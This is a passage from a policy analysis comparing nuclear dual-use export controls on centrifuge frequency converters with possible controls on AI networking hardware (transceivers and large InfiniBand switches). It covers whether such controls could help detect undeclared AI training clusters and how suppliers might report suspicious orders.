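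Inspection powers also matter more than trade data alone. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can make weapons material if the operator rearranges them, so finding a centrifuge plant does not show what it is for. Countries that accept full safeguards must declare all their enrichment plants, whatever their purpose, and inspectors then check how each plant is used. An AI agreement could similarly require owners to declare all large clusters, and inspectors could then check whether each one is used for training or inference.

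### Converters and transceivers compared

The table compares converters with 800G transceivers, the network product that a simple speed threshold would be most likely to catch.

| | Converters of 600 hertz or more | Transceivers of 800G or faster |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian market | Specialized machinery, power supplies and test equipment | About 78 million modules forecast for 2026 |
| Does the threshold separate uses? | Fairly well | Poorly |
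| Makers | Companies in several countries, including the United States, Britain and West Germany in 1978 | Seven of the ten largest are Chinese |
| Duty to report | Export licenses, and reports to the IAEA for centrifuge models | Usually none |
| Speed of change | Britain used 600 hertz in 1978, and the 2019 list still did | Port speeds double every few years |

The size of the market would not by itself make licensing impossible. If the average order were 5,000 modules, governments would have to review about 16,000 orders a year. But nearly all would come from companies building AI data centers openly, so knowing that an order was above the threshold would hardly help officials judge whether the buyer was hiding a cluster.

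A threshold on port speed would also be easier to avoid than the one on converter frequency. A rotor 10 centimeters wide has a wall speed of only 188 meters per second at 600 hertz, 40 percent less than at 1,000 hertz, so a centrifuge builder who stayed below the frequency threshold would need a different machine. A cluster builder could use 100-gigabit ports and accept somewhat slower training, as in the earlier DeepSeek-R1 example.

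Port speeds also change too quickly for the Nuclear Suppliers Group's method of updating its lists. The group agrees on changes every year but sends them to the IAEA for official publication only every three years (Nuclear Suppliers Group slides, 2026). TrendForce estimates that modules of 800G or faster more than tripled their share of shipments between 2024 and 2026, so a threshold that covered only advanced equipment at the start of a three-year cycle could cover most of the market before the end. Raising the threshold each year would keep the list short but would exempt the previous generation of equipment, which can still be used to train large models.

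### The closest match in a network

A large co-packaged switch, such as NVIDIA's 144-port InfiniBand model, is more like a frequency converter, because few companies make it and its buyers are specialized. A three-layer network also needs about one such switch for every 29 accelerators, so an order for a large cluster would be a major sale.

Such an order would also take a larger share of the market. The earlier example, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, would need 3,500 of these switches, containing 250,000 optical engines. That is about 4 percent of the engines that Morgan Stanley expected manufacturers to ship in 2027, whereas the plug-in modules that the engines replace would be less than 0.2 percent of that year's fast transceivers. This advantage may not last, because the same number of engines would be 0.4 percent of TrendForce's forecast for 2028.

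A list that covered these switches would have to set its limit by total capacity instead of the number of ports, because the same switch can have a few fast ports or many slow ones. A limit of 100 terabits per second would cover NVIDIA's 144-port model, which carries 115.2, and leave out smaller switches, including most office switches.

The comparison fails on necessity, the first of the four conditions for a chokepoint. Pakistan could look for another converter maker, but a centrifuge of the usual size still needed a converter with an output above 600 hertz. A cluster builder could avoid large switches by using a larger number of small Ethernet switches with plug-in modules. Controls on large switches would catch only builders who did not expect anyone to check, or who valued efficiency more than secrecy.

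### Reports of odd inquiries

Even a control list that buyers can get around can encourage sellers to talk to their governments. In 1980 Emerson told Britain's Department of Energy about another possible Pakistani order, according to *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023). The company had lost money on an earlier contract and was willing to fill the order, but it knew that publicity could be damaging, so it asked the government first. This gave the government notice before any goods had moved, and so before the purchase could have appeared in customs records. One company's behavior is limited evidence, and Emerson came forward only after the earlier sale had become a political scandal and Britain had introduced licensing.

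A switch maker could do the same if it knew what to look for. An order might be odd because the buyer has no known data center, refuses help with installation, or wants thousands of InfiniBand switches but cannot explain where its accelerators came from. The maker would also need to know which sites the agreement already covered. Odd orders are harder for a transceiver seller to spot, because a standard module can serve many kinds of network and an order for 25,000 is unremarkable.

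Sharing these reports between governments would make it harder for a buyer turned away in one country to succeed in another. Since 1992, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have notified one another when they refuse a dual-use export, and a member that receives the same request is supposed to consult the government that refused it. Since 2004, the group's rules have also provided for controls on unlisted goods when a government has reason to think they are for a weapons program. A similar arrangement for AI could let officials question a suspicious order for small switches or plug-in modules without requiring a license for every sale. It would work best against a builder who had to approach several foreign suppliers, as Pakistan did, and would do little against a Chinese program that bought from Huawei.
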